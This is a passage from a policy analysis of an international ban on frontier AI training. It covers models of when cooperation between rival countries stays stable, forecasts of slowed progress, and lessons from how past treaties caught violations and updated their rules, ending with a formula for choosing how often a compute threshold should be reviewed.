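In this example, cooperation is supportable until month 18.9. If the countries also match each other's safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and remains supportable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without matched safety research, keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8. By then, a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing capacity doubles every three months, cooperation is supportable only until month 10.9.

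An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader but with as many chips would need 4.4 months to catch up. Those two countries could not sustain any agreement at the baseline price of monitoring.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and has no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and control. "Supportable" is also a weak standard, because a 32% chance of detection leaves a country that cheats with a 68% chance of success. In the model, losing the lead is a disaster in itself, even though a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the top of the scale first. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat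 to restart would not deter anyone. Cooperation would then be supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the dates. Growth in computing capacity shortened the response window in every case Gan tried that started with one. A treaty could remove this effect by limiting the total number of chips, but MIRI's draft lets monitored factories keep making them.

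### Other models of slower progress

A ban might slow the growth of computation without halting development. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what that would do to the time horizon, METR's measure of task length. The horizon for 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computation also grew at a steady rate. They conclude that the two growth rates are proportional:

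future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If computation grew half as fast, the horizon would double every 14 months. The result depends on an equation for algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of training methods, E is the computation available for experiments, λ is how strongly progress depends on E, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation does not include researchers' labour, whether human or AI.

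Under the underlying equation, freezing computation would slow progress gradually. The proportional rule, taken literally, implies that progress would stop, but it ignores the period of adjustment. If β is 1 and E is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If efficiency starts out growing 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, it would rise about sevenfold in five years instead of 525-fold. The value of β is assumed here, but the example shows that a freeze on experiments could slow progress greatly and still leave a fixed training threshold much looser than before.

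Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training computation and time horizon on different sizes of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. After they accounted for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. This suggests that time horizon rises steadily with training computation, but it does not test whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research, which is a reason to doubt that Whitfill and colleagues' equation still holds.

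Using OpenAI's own spending projections and assuming no ban, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Someone who used the old trend as a baseline could therefore credit a ban with four years of delay that slower spending growth caused.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful about caps on computation. Many of the 36 pretraining innovations Barnett studied needed only a few chips, as Scher also points out, so Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. But for innovations that need significant resources, the requirement doubles each year, so a fixed cap might restrict more of them over time.

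The four models differ mainly in what they count as the bottleneck:

| Model | Restriction | Result | Assumption most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days' delay | Continuing research makes up nearly all the lost time |
| Gan | Two countries pause while chips accumulate | Cooperation supportable to month 18.9 | The payoffs, and that losing the lead is decisive |
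| Whitfill and colleagues | Computation grows more slowly | Half the compute growth, half the horizon growth | AI researchers cannot replace scarce computation |
| Barnett | Caps on computation for research | Caps alone have limited effect on innovation | Future innovations will resemble past ones |

A delay may also disappear when a ban ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training leads to rapid progress later only if progress can catch up to where it would have been and the restriction either ends suddenly or is evaded. If a ban holds capabilities back by two years and developers recover 18 months of that within a year of its repeal, the lasting delay is six months. An oversight body should therefore estimate the delay both while the ban is in force and after a possible repeal.

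Delay is also more useful at some times than at others. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause ending before the most dangerous period may add no time to that period, and could even shorten it. Caps that rise at an adjustable rate would let governments respond as they learn more.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares two rules that would slow AI progress. One lets companies use only 5% of their computation for capability research, and causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The other lets companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and slows progress more at higher levels of capability. Two rules with the same total delay could therefore differ a good deal in how much they reduce the danger.

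### Registering the baseline in advance

Critics and supporters of a ban can both fairly object that an estimate of its effectiveness follows from the baseline the analyst chose. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger is assumed to end when the first country reaches the top of the scale, and a 79% chance if the other country's programme is assumed to continue. An analyst could choose between those assumptions after seeing which gave the more convenient answer.

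Medical researchers face a similar temptation, so they register a trial before it starts, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. An oversight body could do the same by publishing its baseline before the ban starts, along with the data, the code and the formula for calculating the ban's effect. It should publish as early as possible, because developers who expect a ban might rush to finish large runs or cancel them, and either would distort a baseline taken on the last day before the ban.

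Developers should register their plans too. A company could confidentially tell the oversight body the size and start date of its next three training runs, with contracts for chips and electricity as evidence. If the company later claimed to have postponed a run, the body could check the original date. If a ban were imposed, these records would help show what developers had intended to build, though companies could exaggerate their plans to claim credit for restraint.

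Once a ban is in force, no one can directly test a forecast of what would have happened without it. But forecasters can test their models on the months before the ban starts, and on past data not used to build them. They can also make conditional forecasts about the ban itself. A team might predict that training efficiency will improve by a factor of 1 to 1.5 a year if the research ban works, and by 2 to 4 if violators or AI systems continue the research. A measured threefold gain in a year would then be evidence that the ban is not working. "Progress will slow" would be a poor forecast, because almost any decline would fit it.

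The body should also say in advance how it will judge the forecasters. If a team gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 results should fall inside them. If the errors were independent, a well-calibrated team would have only about a 1% chance of 11 or fewer results falling inside. The errors often would not be independent, because one unexpected advance could upset many forecasts at once, so the body should include different years and different kinds of quantity.

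It should also hire rival teams, including one that expects chips to limit progress and one that expects AI researchers to overcome much of the chip shortage. At least one team should be sceptical of restrictions, because it would be more likely to challenge a baseline that made the ban look good. IFP, for example, stresses the benefits of advanced AI and would redirect resources away from automated AI research only after that research crossed thresholds set by careful analysis.

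Using two teams adds little if they share the same inputs. Gan takes the 18-month timetable and a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose the numbers "for the sake of example". If the two models agreed on a result that depended on those inputs, their agreement would be weak evidence for it. Each team should list the sources of its main inputs and rerun its model with the other team's values.

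Estimates of how long a ban has delayed a dangerous capability should be reported as a range. Suppose three teams had predicted that, without a ban, someone would reach the capability after 14, 24 or 40 months, and 30 months into the ban nobody has. The first forecast implies a delay of at least 16 months and the second at least six, but the third gives no evidence yet of any delay. An average would hide that disagreement.

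Analysts who register a baseline in advance can answer the accusation that they chose it to fit the result. The baseline could still be wrong, even if the team had an excellent record before the ban, if AI started doing research in a way nobody had modelled. Forecasters should be free to update their estimates when they learn something like METR's findings at Anthropic, but the body should keep the original on record, date the revision and require a reason. If the estimated delay from the ban is six months under the original baseline and 15 under the revised one, governments should see both figures.

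## How earlier treaty bodies found failures and changed their rules

An AI ban with a baseline registered in advance would be unusual, because hardly anyone has measured whether treaties work. States have made more than 250,000 of them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that put a number on a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, a co-author said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

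In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on trade and finance mostly achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average, and an AI ban would probably count as a security treaty. Of the four design features they compared (complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means that some authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. They concluded that without it, treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort.

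That finding is awkward for anyone designing an oversight body, but the sample has serious limits. It covers 53 treaties, about 0.02% of the total, and researchers study treaties for which data exist. Trade treaties may look effective partly because customs officers record trade. To combine such different outcomes, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. A high value means that the effect stands out from the noise, but the effect could still be small. An average over a whole field also hides individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer among environmental treaties.

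Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described. The most striking harmful result is that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights ratings and more child labour. But *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* warns that changes over time in the standards for reporting abuses bias the ratings. A country could score worse because monitors had become stricter.

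*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* had at least listed the planned comparisons beforehand, including those by policy field and by enforcement. The finding on oversight is best read as a warning that monitoring alone may not change much. In human rights treaties, oversight often means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from inspectors counting chips.

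Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds. This gives some support to the small Executive Council in MIRI's draft, although small groups may just be more like-minded. Effects looked largest around the time of signing. Studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. If large training runs dropped sharply in the first year, an oversight body should therefore be cautious about assuming that the drop would last.

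### How air samples exposed a banned gas

The best example of a treaty system catching a violation comes from the Montreal Protocol. By 2010 it had banned production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, for nearly all uses worldwide, and governments reported almost no production. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had averaged about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. This was about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, more than before emissions began rising in 2012.

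They worked it out from the amount of CFC-11 in the air:

yearly change in stock = emissions − stock / lifetime

The atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of the gas, which has a lifetime of about 52 years, so roughly 100,000 tonnes break down each year. The stock shrinks by about 46,000 tonnes a year if factories, old fridges and old foam together emit 54,000 tonnes, but by only about 33,000 if they emit 67,000. The actual decline slowed by about half after 2012, partly because air circulation changed.

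Researchers then had to rule out innocent explanations. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* describes the main one, which is that equipment made before the ban can keep leaking for decades. Producers may also still make some CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, which makes it harder to compare reported production with measured emissions. But leaks from a stock that nobody is adding to should gradually fall, and *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* concludes that only new illegal production could explain the increase.

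Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source, because winds carry air to them from China. In 2019 researchers reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts eastern China's share of the global increase at around 60%. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which can escape during CFC-11 production, were also high there, so the foam makers were probably not just using up old supplies. Nobody firmly located the remaining 40%, since many regions have no station close enough.

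The air samples could show how much gas was escaping and roughly where, but not who was responsible. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, close to their average for 2008–2012. The timing makes it very likely that exposing the illegal use of CFC-11 led to the fall.

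Atmospheric measurements revealed the CFC-11 violation because the gas has no natural source, survives long enough to spread around the world and breaks down at a known rate. A country cannot keep it inside its borders, so scientists elsewhere could measure the violation without permission and compare the result with what governments had reported. An AI oversight body would want to make the same kind of comparison, but the heat from a hidden training run doesn't build up in the atmosphere in a form that someone in another country can trace back to chips.

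Almost six years passed between the start of the rise and the first paper on it. *Unfinished business* describes this detection as quick, and it was quick enough for the ozone layer, which Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues (2023) still expect to return to its pre-1980 level by mid-century if countries comply. A delay that long would be useless to a body trying to catch a training run that takes a month. Exposing one violation also does not always end others nearby. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* analysed about 12,000 air samples and found that eastern China was still emitting 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the deadline for ending the uses that release it.

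### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons list

Besides finding violations, treaty bodies sometimes have to update rules that have become outdated. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

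The attack was already illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not its drafters had heard of it. But the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals states must routinely declare and open to inspection, and no Novichok was on them. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces how members added them through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention:

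- In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal. Several states had called for a change in April without realising that a member had to propose one.
- In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council approved it. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
- In February the council voted down a rival Russian list, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the technical requirements.
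- In April, within the 90 days allowed, Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members.
- In November the conference adopted the first proposal and a modified Russian one together, by consensus.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the director-general had notified members, according to OPCW (2020). This was 27 months after the poisoning and nearly 20 months after the formal proposal. If nobody had objected in April 2019, the original proposal could have taken effect around October of that year, so the objections delayed the changes by roughly eight months. They also gave Russia time to get some of its own chemicals listed. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia then dropped its opposition.

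This was fast for arms control, and more impressive because the accused country took part. But according to Chemistry World, these were the first chemicals members had added since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked at Novichoks in 2011, but published accounts of their structure conflicted and nobody could verify them, so the advisers had little to act on until somebody used a Novichok. Drafters of an AI ban should worry about that delay more than about the 27 months, because an oversight body might also hear rumours of a dangerous training method for years and get proof only from a disaster.

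A gap in the new list soon became apparent. In August 2020, two months after the list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Kelle therefore recommends that members reaffirm the general ban instead of relying on lists. That ban hasn't stopped the poisonings either. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said that Navalny had "highly likely" been killed in 2024 with another poison, epibatidine, and accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

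The research rules in MIRI's draft have the same two layers, a broad aim and a list of restricted work. A developer could combine permitted parts of several restricted methods, much as the makers of the 2020 poison did, and the list would always lag behind new methods.

### Ozone limits that bind without ratification

The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for changing its rules. Members need an amendment to control a new chemical, and it binds only the states that ratify it. They can use an adjustment to cut an already listed chemical faster or further, and it binds every member automatically, normally six months after formal notice. Members have always reached consensus on adjustments, but if they fail to, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones.

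Members used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustment changed the original halving of the main CFCs to a complete phase-out and took effect in March 1991. The amendment added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and took effect 17 months later, in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

Changing the rules still took a while when counted from the discovery of the problem instead of the vote. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica and that the 1987 cuts would be too small. The stricter limit took effect exactly three years later. The next example was faster. In March 2007 several countries proposed an earlier end to HCFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs. Members agreed in September, and the new dates became binding in May 2008, 14 months after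 the proposal.

Technical panels supplied much of the evidence for these changes. *Unfinished business* calls members' willingness to act on the panels' findings a keystone of the protocol's success. Scientists publish a full assessment every four years, according to ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*. Industry also helped, since chemical companies had substitutes they could sell. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so they had less to gain from staying out.

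Members could lower a training threshold by adjustment, because this changes the level of a control they have already accepted. Extending a treaty from training to research would be more like adding a chemical. But nobody sells a substitute for frontier AI as DuPont did for CFCs, so each cut in the threshold would probably meet stronger resistance than the last.

### New drugs, one at a time

In international drug control, the things being banned keep changing. Under the UN drug conventions, experts at the World Health Organization review a substance and recommend controls, and the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on the recommendations. Countries do not have to ratify the result.

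Isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid stronger than heroin, was on sale in Europe by April 2019. The experts recommended controls in late 2020, and the commission agreed in April 2021. By then chemists were already selling close relatives of the drug. The commission controlled metonitazene in 2022, protonitazene and etonitazepyne in 2023, butonitazene in 2024 and four more relatives in 2025. Each decision was reasonably quick, but controlling the drugs a few at a time has been slow. European countries alone detected 47 new psychoactive substances in 2024, while the following March the commission voted to control six substances, one of them an old muscle relaxant.

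Controls lag behind new drugs because the experts need evidence of harm for each substance, and collecting it takes time when few people have used the drug. A chemist can change one part of the molecule much faster. Some countries use temporary powers to act sooner. The United States placed isotonitazene under emergency controls in August 2020, eight months before the UN vote, and worked on the permanent decision afterwards.

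Another response is to ban a whole class of drugs. In May 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-related substances, including ones that nobody had yet made. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell sharply, as intended, but people kept dying of synthetic opioids. Suppliers switched to selling the ingredients, which Mexican gangs made into fentanyl, and some chemists moved on to nitazenes, the family that includes isotonitazene.

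Controlling AI models one at a time would work less well than controlling drugs that way. Developers can fine-tune a published model into a new version in an afternoon, and anyone can copy the result. A ban therefore needs general definitions, like the precursor skills in ControlAI's draft bill. These are harder to apply because a court has to decide whether a system meets them, whereas a laboratory can identify isotonitazene from a sample.

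### Crypto-assets and computer crime

Some bodies can change what states are expected to do without amending a treaty. FATF, the money laundering task force, issues Recommendations that aren't based on one. It published a report on the risks of virtual currencies in June 2014, extended Recommendation 15 to cover these currencies in October 2018, and added detailed requirements in June 2019. Countries now have to license or register crypto exchanges and make them pass on the identities of people sending and receiving money, as banks do.

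FATF took five years to get from its first report to the detailed rules, and spent most of that time deciding to act. Countries then took longer to comply. By April 2024, 75% of the jurisdictions that FATF and its partners had assessed on this point (97 of 130) complied only partially or not at all. The share was the same a year earlier, in a smaller sample. By April 2025, about 30% of 138 jurisdictions were at least largely compliant, far below the average for FATF's Recommendations as a whole.

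These technical compliance ratings don't show whether criminals launder less money through crypto, but they do suggest that changing the text was easier than getting countries to adopt the changes. Criminals can use an exchange in a country that hasn't adopted them, and an AI developer could use a data centre in a country that is similarly behind on AI rules. FATF usually puts pressure on countries with weak controls by listing them publicly, which works because banks avoid the countries listed. An AI body would need a similar source of pressure, perhaps the supply of chips.

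Members of the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, signed in Budapest in 2001, have an easier way to keep up with new technology. The convention defines offences in general terms, such as gaining access to a computer system without right or interfering with data. A committee of its members adopts guidance notes explaining how these offences apply to new kinds of crime. In the first note, in 2012, the committee confirmed that "computer system" covers devices such as smartphones. Later notes cover networks of hijacked computers, interference in elections and, in 2022, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until a ransom is paid.

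A note needs no ratification, but it can still come late. Hackers published stolen Democratic Party emails in July 2016, during the American election campaign, and the note on elections followed in July 2019. The delay mattered little because the old offences already applied, and American prosecutors had charged 12 Russian officers a year before the note came out. When members wanted new powers to obtain electronic evidence across borders, they had to negotiate a protocol. Talks began in 2017, and the protocol opened for signature in May 2022. Three years later, too few states had ratified it to bring it into force.

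A guidance note can explain an offence but cannot create one, since courts do not normally convict people for conduct that the law did not cover at the time. For an AI ban, a note might specify that training a model on another model's output counts as training, or specify how to add up computation that a developer has split between two companies. It could not extend a limit on training to the use of existing models. The British draft bill's broad wording would leave more room for such notes than MIRI's figures in FLOP do, but developers would be less certain about what is legal.

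### Conferences every five years

The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons depend much more on large conferences. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held 11 reviews since 1975. In 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, they each time agreed on a document assessing the treaty. In 1995 they adopted a package of decisions but no review of how the treaty was working, according to NTI's *The NPT Review Process*. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts that year as a success, so either four or five of the 11 reviews succeeded, depending on whether 1995 is included.

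NPT review conferences adopt final documents by consensus, and the last three failed to reach it. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states, the president of the conference did not put the eight-page text to a decision. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

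Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. That would help, but a review that avoids the most serious accusations would leave much of its job undone. In 1975, diplomats got around their disagreements and reached consensus only by attaching separate statements and reservations, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*. An AI body that did the same could produce an agreed report that each government reads differently.

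The treaty stays in force when a review conference fails, and IAEA inspectors keep working. The five-yearly conference is a poor way to change the rules, but the nuclear system has others. The IAEA's governing board, for example, approved stronger inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

Members of the biological weapons treaty have agreed on some kind of final document at eight of their nine reviews; the main exception was the one they suspended in 2001. By that measure, the treaty has a far better record than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet it still has no inspectors, 37 years after the first major defector left the Soviet biological weapons programme. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

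*The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, an American statement on EIN Presswire, describes how the convention's 2022 review set up a working group on subjects including verification and scientific advances. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) gives a daily account of the group's August meeting. By the second day, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6% of the text, but this was provisional until they agreed on the whole. Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally binding", and delegates had to clarify whether "biannually" in an old document meant twice a year or every two years.

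The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* suggests that members will still be arguing then about controls on transfers of biological materials. The group's report goes to a review conference in 2027, and the chair has warned that if the conference merely starts a new process, members might have to wait until 2032 to put the results into practice. The ban itself may have worked better than the procedures for updating it, since biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit.

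Treaty conferences can fail to review how states are carrying out the treaty. In November 2026, procedural disputes prevented such a review by the members of a treaty on conventional weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The members did agree, after more than ten years of discussion, to spend two years drawing up rules on autonomous weapons.

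### What made some changes faster

The last column of the table shows how far the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall over the same period if algorithmic progress cut it to a third each year.

| Change | From | To | Time | Fall in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazene controls | On sale in Europe, April 2019 | UN vote, April 2021 | 24 months | 9-fold |
| Novichok listing | Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | In force, June 2020 | 27 months | 12-fold |
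| Complete CFC phase-out | Scientists' warning, March 1988 | In force, March 1991 | 36 months | 27-fold |
| Guidance on election interference | Stolen emails published, July 2016 | Note adopted, July 2019 | 36 months | 27-fold |
| FATF rules on crypto-assets | First report, June 2014 | Detailed rules, June 2019 | 60 months | 243-fold |
| Biological weapons inspections | First major Soviet defector, October 1989 | None by December 2026 | 37 years so far | – |

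The starting points are a matter of judgement. Dating the Novichok problem from 2011, when the OPCW's advisers first considered it, would give nine years. The order would also change if the table counted only the time from a formal proposal, which was 14 months for the HCFC dates in 2007–2008.

In the successful cases, a standing body could change a list, a date or an interpretation without asking every parliament to ratify it. Members had already accepted the general prohibition, so they were arguing about a detail, and scientists or technical staff had usually done the preparatory work. The OPCW and the ozone members both used consensus successfully, but they could vote if it failed, which gave objectors a reason to bargain. At an NPT review, a government that refuses to agree prevents the meeting from adopting a document, which is sometimes the outcome it wants.

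Little of this depends on the subject, so an AI treaty could copy the procedures, but it would lack some of the conditions that made them work. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a Novichok, so listing it cost industry almost nothing. Lowering a training threshold could wipe out investments worth billions of dollars, and the governments voting on it would include those with the most to lose. The evidence was also easier to agree on. A laboratory can establish a molecule's structure, so Russia could dispute who had used the poison but could not dispute for long what it was. An AI model's test scores depend much more on who runs the tests.

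Most earlier treaties could also respond late without causing great harm. CFC-11 emissions rose for several years and did some extra damage to the ozone layer, but it is still expected to recover. The OPCW took 27 months to list the Novichoks, but the general ban applied throughout and each attack harmed a few people. By contrast, if a developer published a dangerous model, nobody could recall the copies. Even the last step of these procedures would be too slow for AI. The OPCW's rules leave 180 days between notice of a change and its entry into force, so that states can adapt their laws and declarations. If the training threshold were about to fall, someone with 1,000 H100s who heard about it could finish six training runs at the old limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time, all legal if the regulator had approved them.

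## How often an AI ban would need review, and who could change it

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft chose the same figure in 2025. If algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model trained at the limit in 2025 would match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023. The proposed limit would then have become about nine times looser in two years, before any state had adopted it. A ban in force would loosen in the same way between reviews.

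### The schedules in the drafts and laws

| Text | Scheduled review | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Conference of all members every three years | Emergency changes that last 30 days |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Conference at least once a year | National plans for halting a dangerous training run |
| British draft bill | Precautions every six months; register of computing suppliers every year | Emergency directions of up to six months |
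| EU AI Act | Prohibited practices every year; the whole law by August 2029, then every four years | The European Commission can change the computation threshold when necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Definitions every year, starting by January 2027 | None; the legislature has to act |

The nuclear and biological weapons treaties hold their review conferences every five years. Scher and colleagues chose three because AI changes faster than the technologies those treaties cover, and they accept that even three may be too long. The Coalition Technical Body can still propose new thresholds at any time. If waiting would be a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

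Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, because they consider it an imperfect proxy that will need updating. But their articles on the conference don't include a voting rule, and they give the power to adjust the limit to an international agency that states would still have to negotiate. In the first few years, a conference might therefore agree that the limit was too high but have no procedure for lowering it.

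Miotti now runs ControlAI, whose draft bill for Britain has the shortest review interval. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". It would explain how AI work could improve a precursor skill, how each precaution reduces that risk, why the precautions together are adequate, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months, and whenever the precautions changed.

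That is a good way to test the reasoning behind the precautions, but ControlAI's draft does not require anyone to check whether the criminal offences have reduced forbidden development. Three to five years after an Act becomes law, British government departments normally publish a memorandum on how it has worked. If the offences had simply driven the work abroad, the government might not formally examine the problem until then.

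Two existing laws also have update clauses, though neither is a ban on frontier AI. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can amend that figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department's first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027 and the EU's first full evaluation is due in 2029, so it is too early to tell how well either clause works.

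### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a training threshold is right on the day it takes effect. As before, g is the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. Let T be the review interval and L the delay between a review and the new limit taking effect, both in years. By the time the new limit takes effect, the old one has loosened by a factor of

g^(T + L)

| Review interval | Decision delay | Loosening at g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
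|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 3 years | 6 months | 11 | 47 | 3,200 |
| 1 year | None | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 6 months | None | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The column for g = 10 is a pessimistic case based on thin data.

Each month a body takes to act loosens its limit as much as an extra month between reviews. At g = 3, if the body reviews the limit once a year and takes six months to act, the limit loosens 5.2-fold. Reviewing twice a year would reduce that to 3-fold, and keeping the yearly review but acting within a month would reduce it to 3.3-fold. Faster decisions may be the better choice because they don't require twice as many conferences.

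Drafters can also allow for progress by setting the limit below the point where they think the danger begins. If this safety margin is a factor of M, it lasts

ln M / ln g years

A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. The review interval and the delay together have to fit within that time. With a six-month delay, the longest safe interval would be about 19 months at g = 3 and six months at g = 10.

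Nobody knows what margin the MIRI limit has. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would be just capable enough to be dangerous, the margin is a factor of 100, which lasts 4.2 years at g = 3 but only two at g = 10. A first conference after three years would then come more than a year before the margin runs out at g = 3, but a year after it runs out at g = 10.

The limit can't be lowered at every review indefinitely. At g = 3, the MIRI limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within 4.2 years just to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, can do a 10^22 FLOP run in about a week if they use fast 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume. The oversight body could forbid training on that scale but would have little chance of detecting it. If the ban on research brought g down to 1.2, the same fall would take 25 years, and the limit would loosen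 only 1.7-fold between reviews held every three years. The research ban therefore affects how long the treaty can last more than the review schedule does.

It would make sense to set the date of each review from the latest estimate of g, using the upper end of the range because a late review could do much more harm than an early one. If tests put g between 1.5 and 6, a tenfold margin might last 5.7 years at the low end or 1.3 years at the high end. Based on the 1.3-year figure and a six-month delay, the next review should start within about nine months.

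Until the estimates improve, reviewing the limit every six months seems about right. Reviews of whether the ban works need to be further apart, perhaps two or three years, because measurements taken a few months apart are too noisy for reviewers to tell a real slowdown from chance. Inspection rules might need more frequent review as a ban goes on, since in Gan's model the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as chips accumulate.

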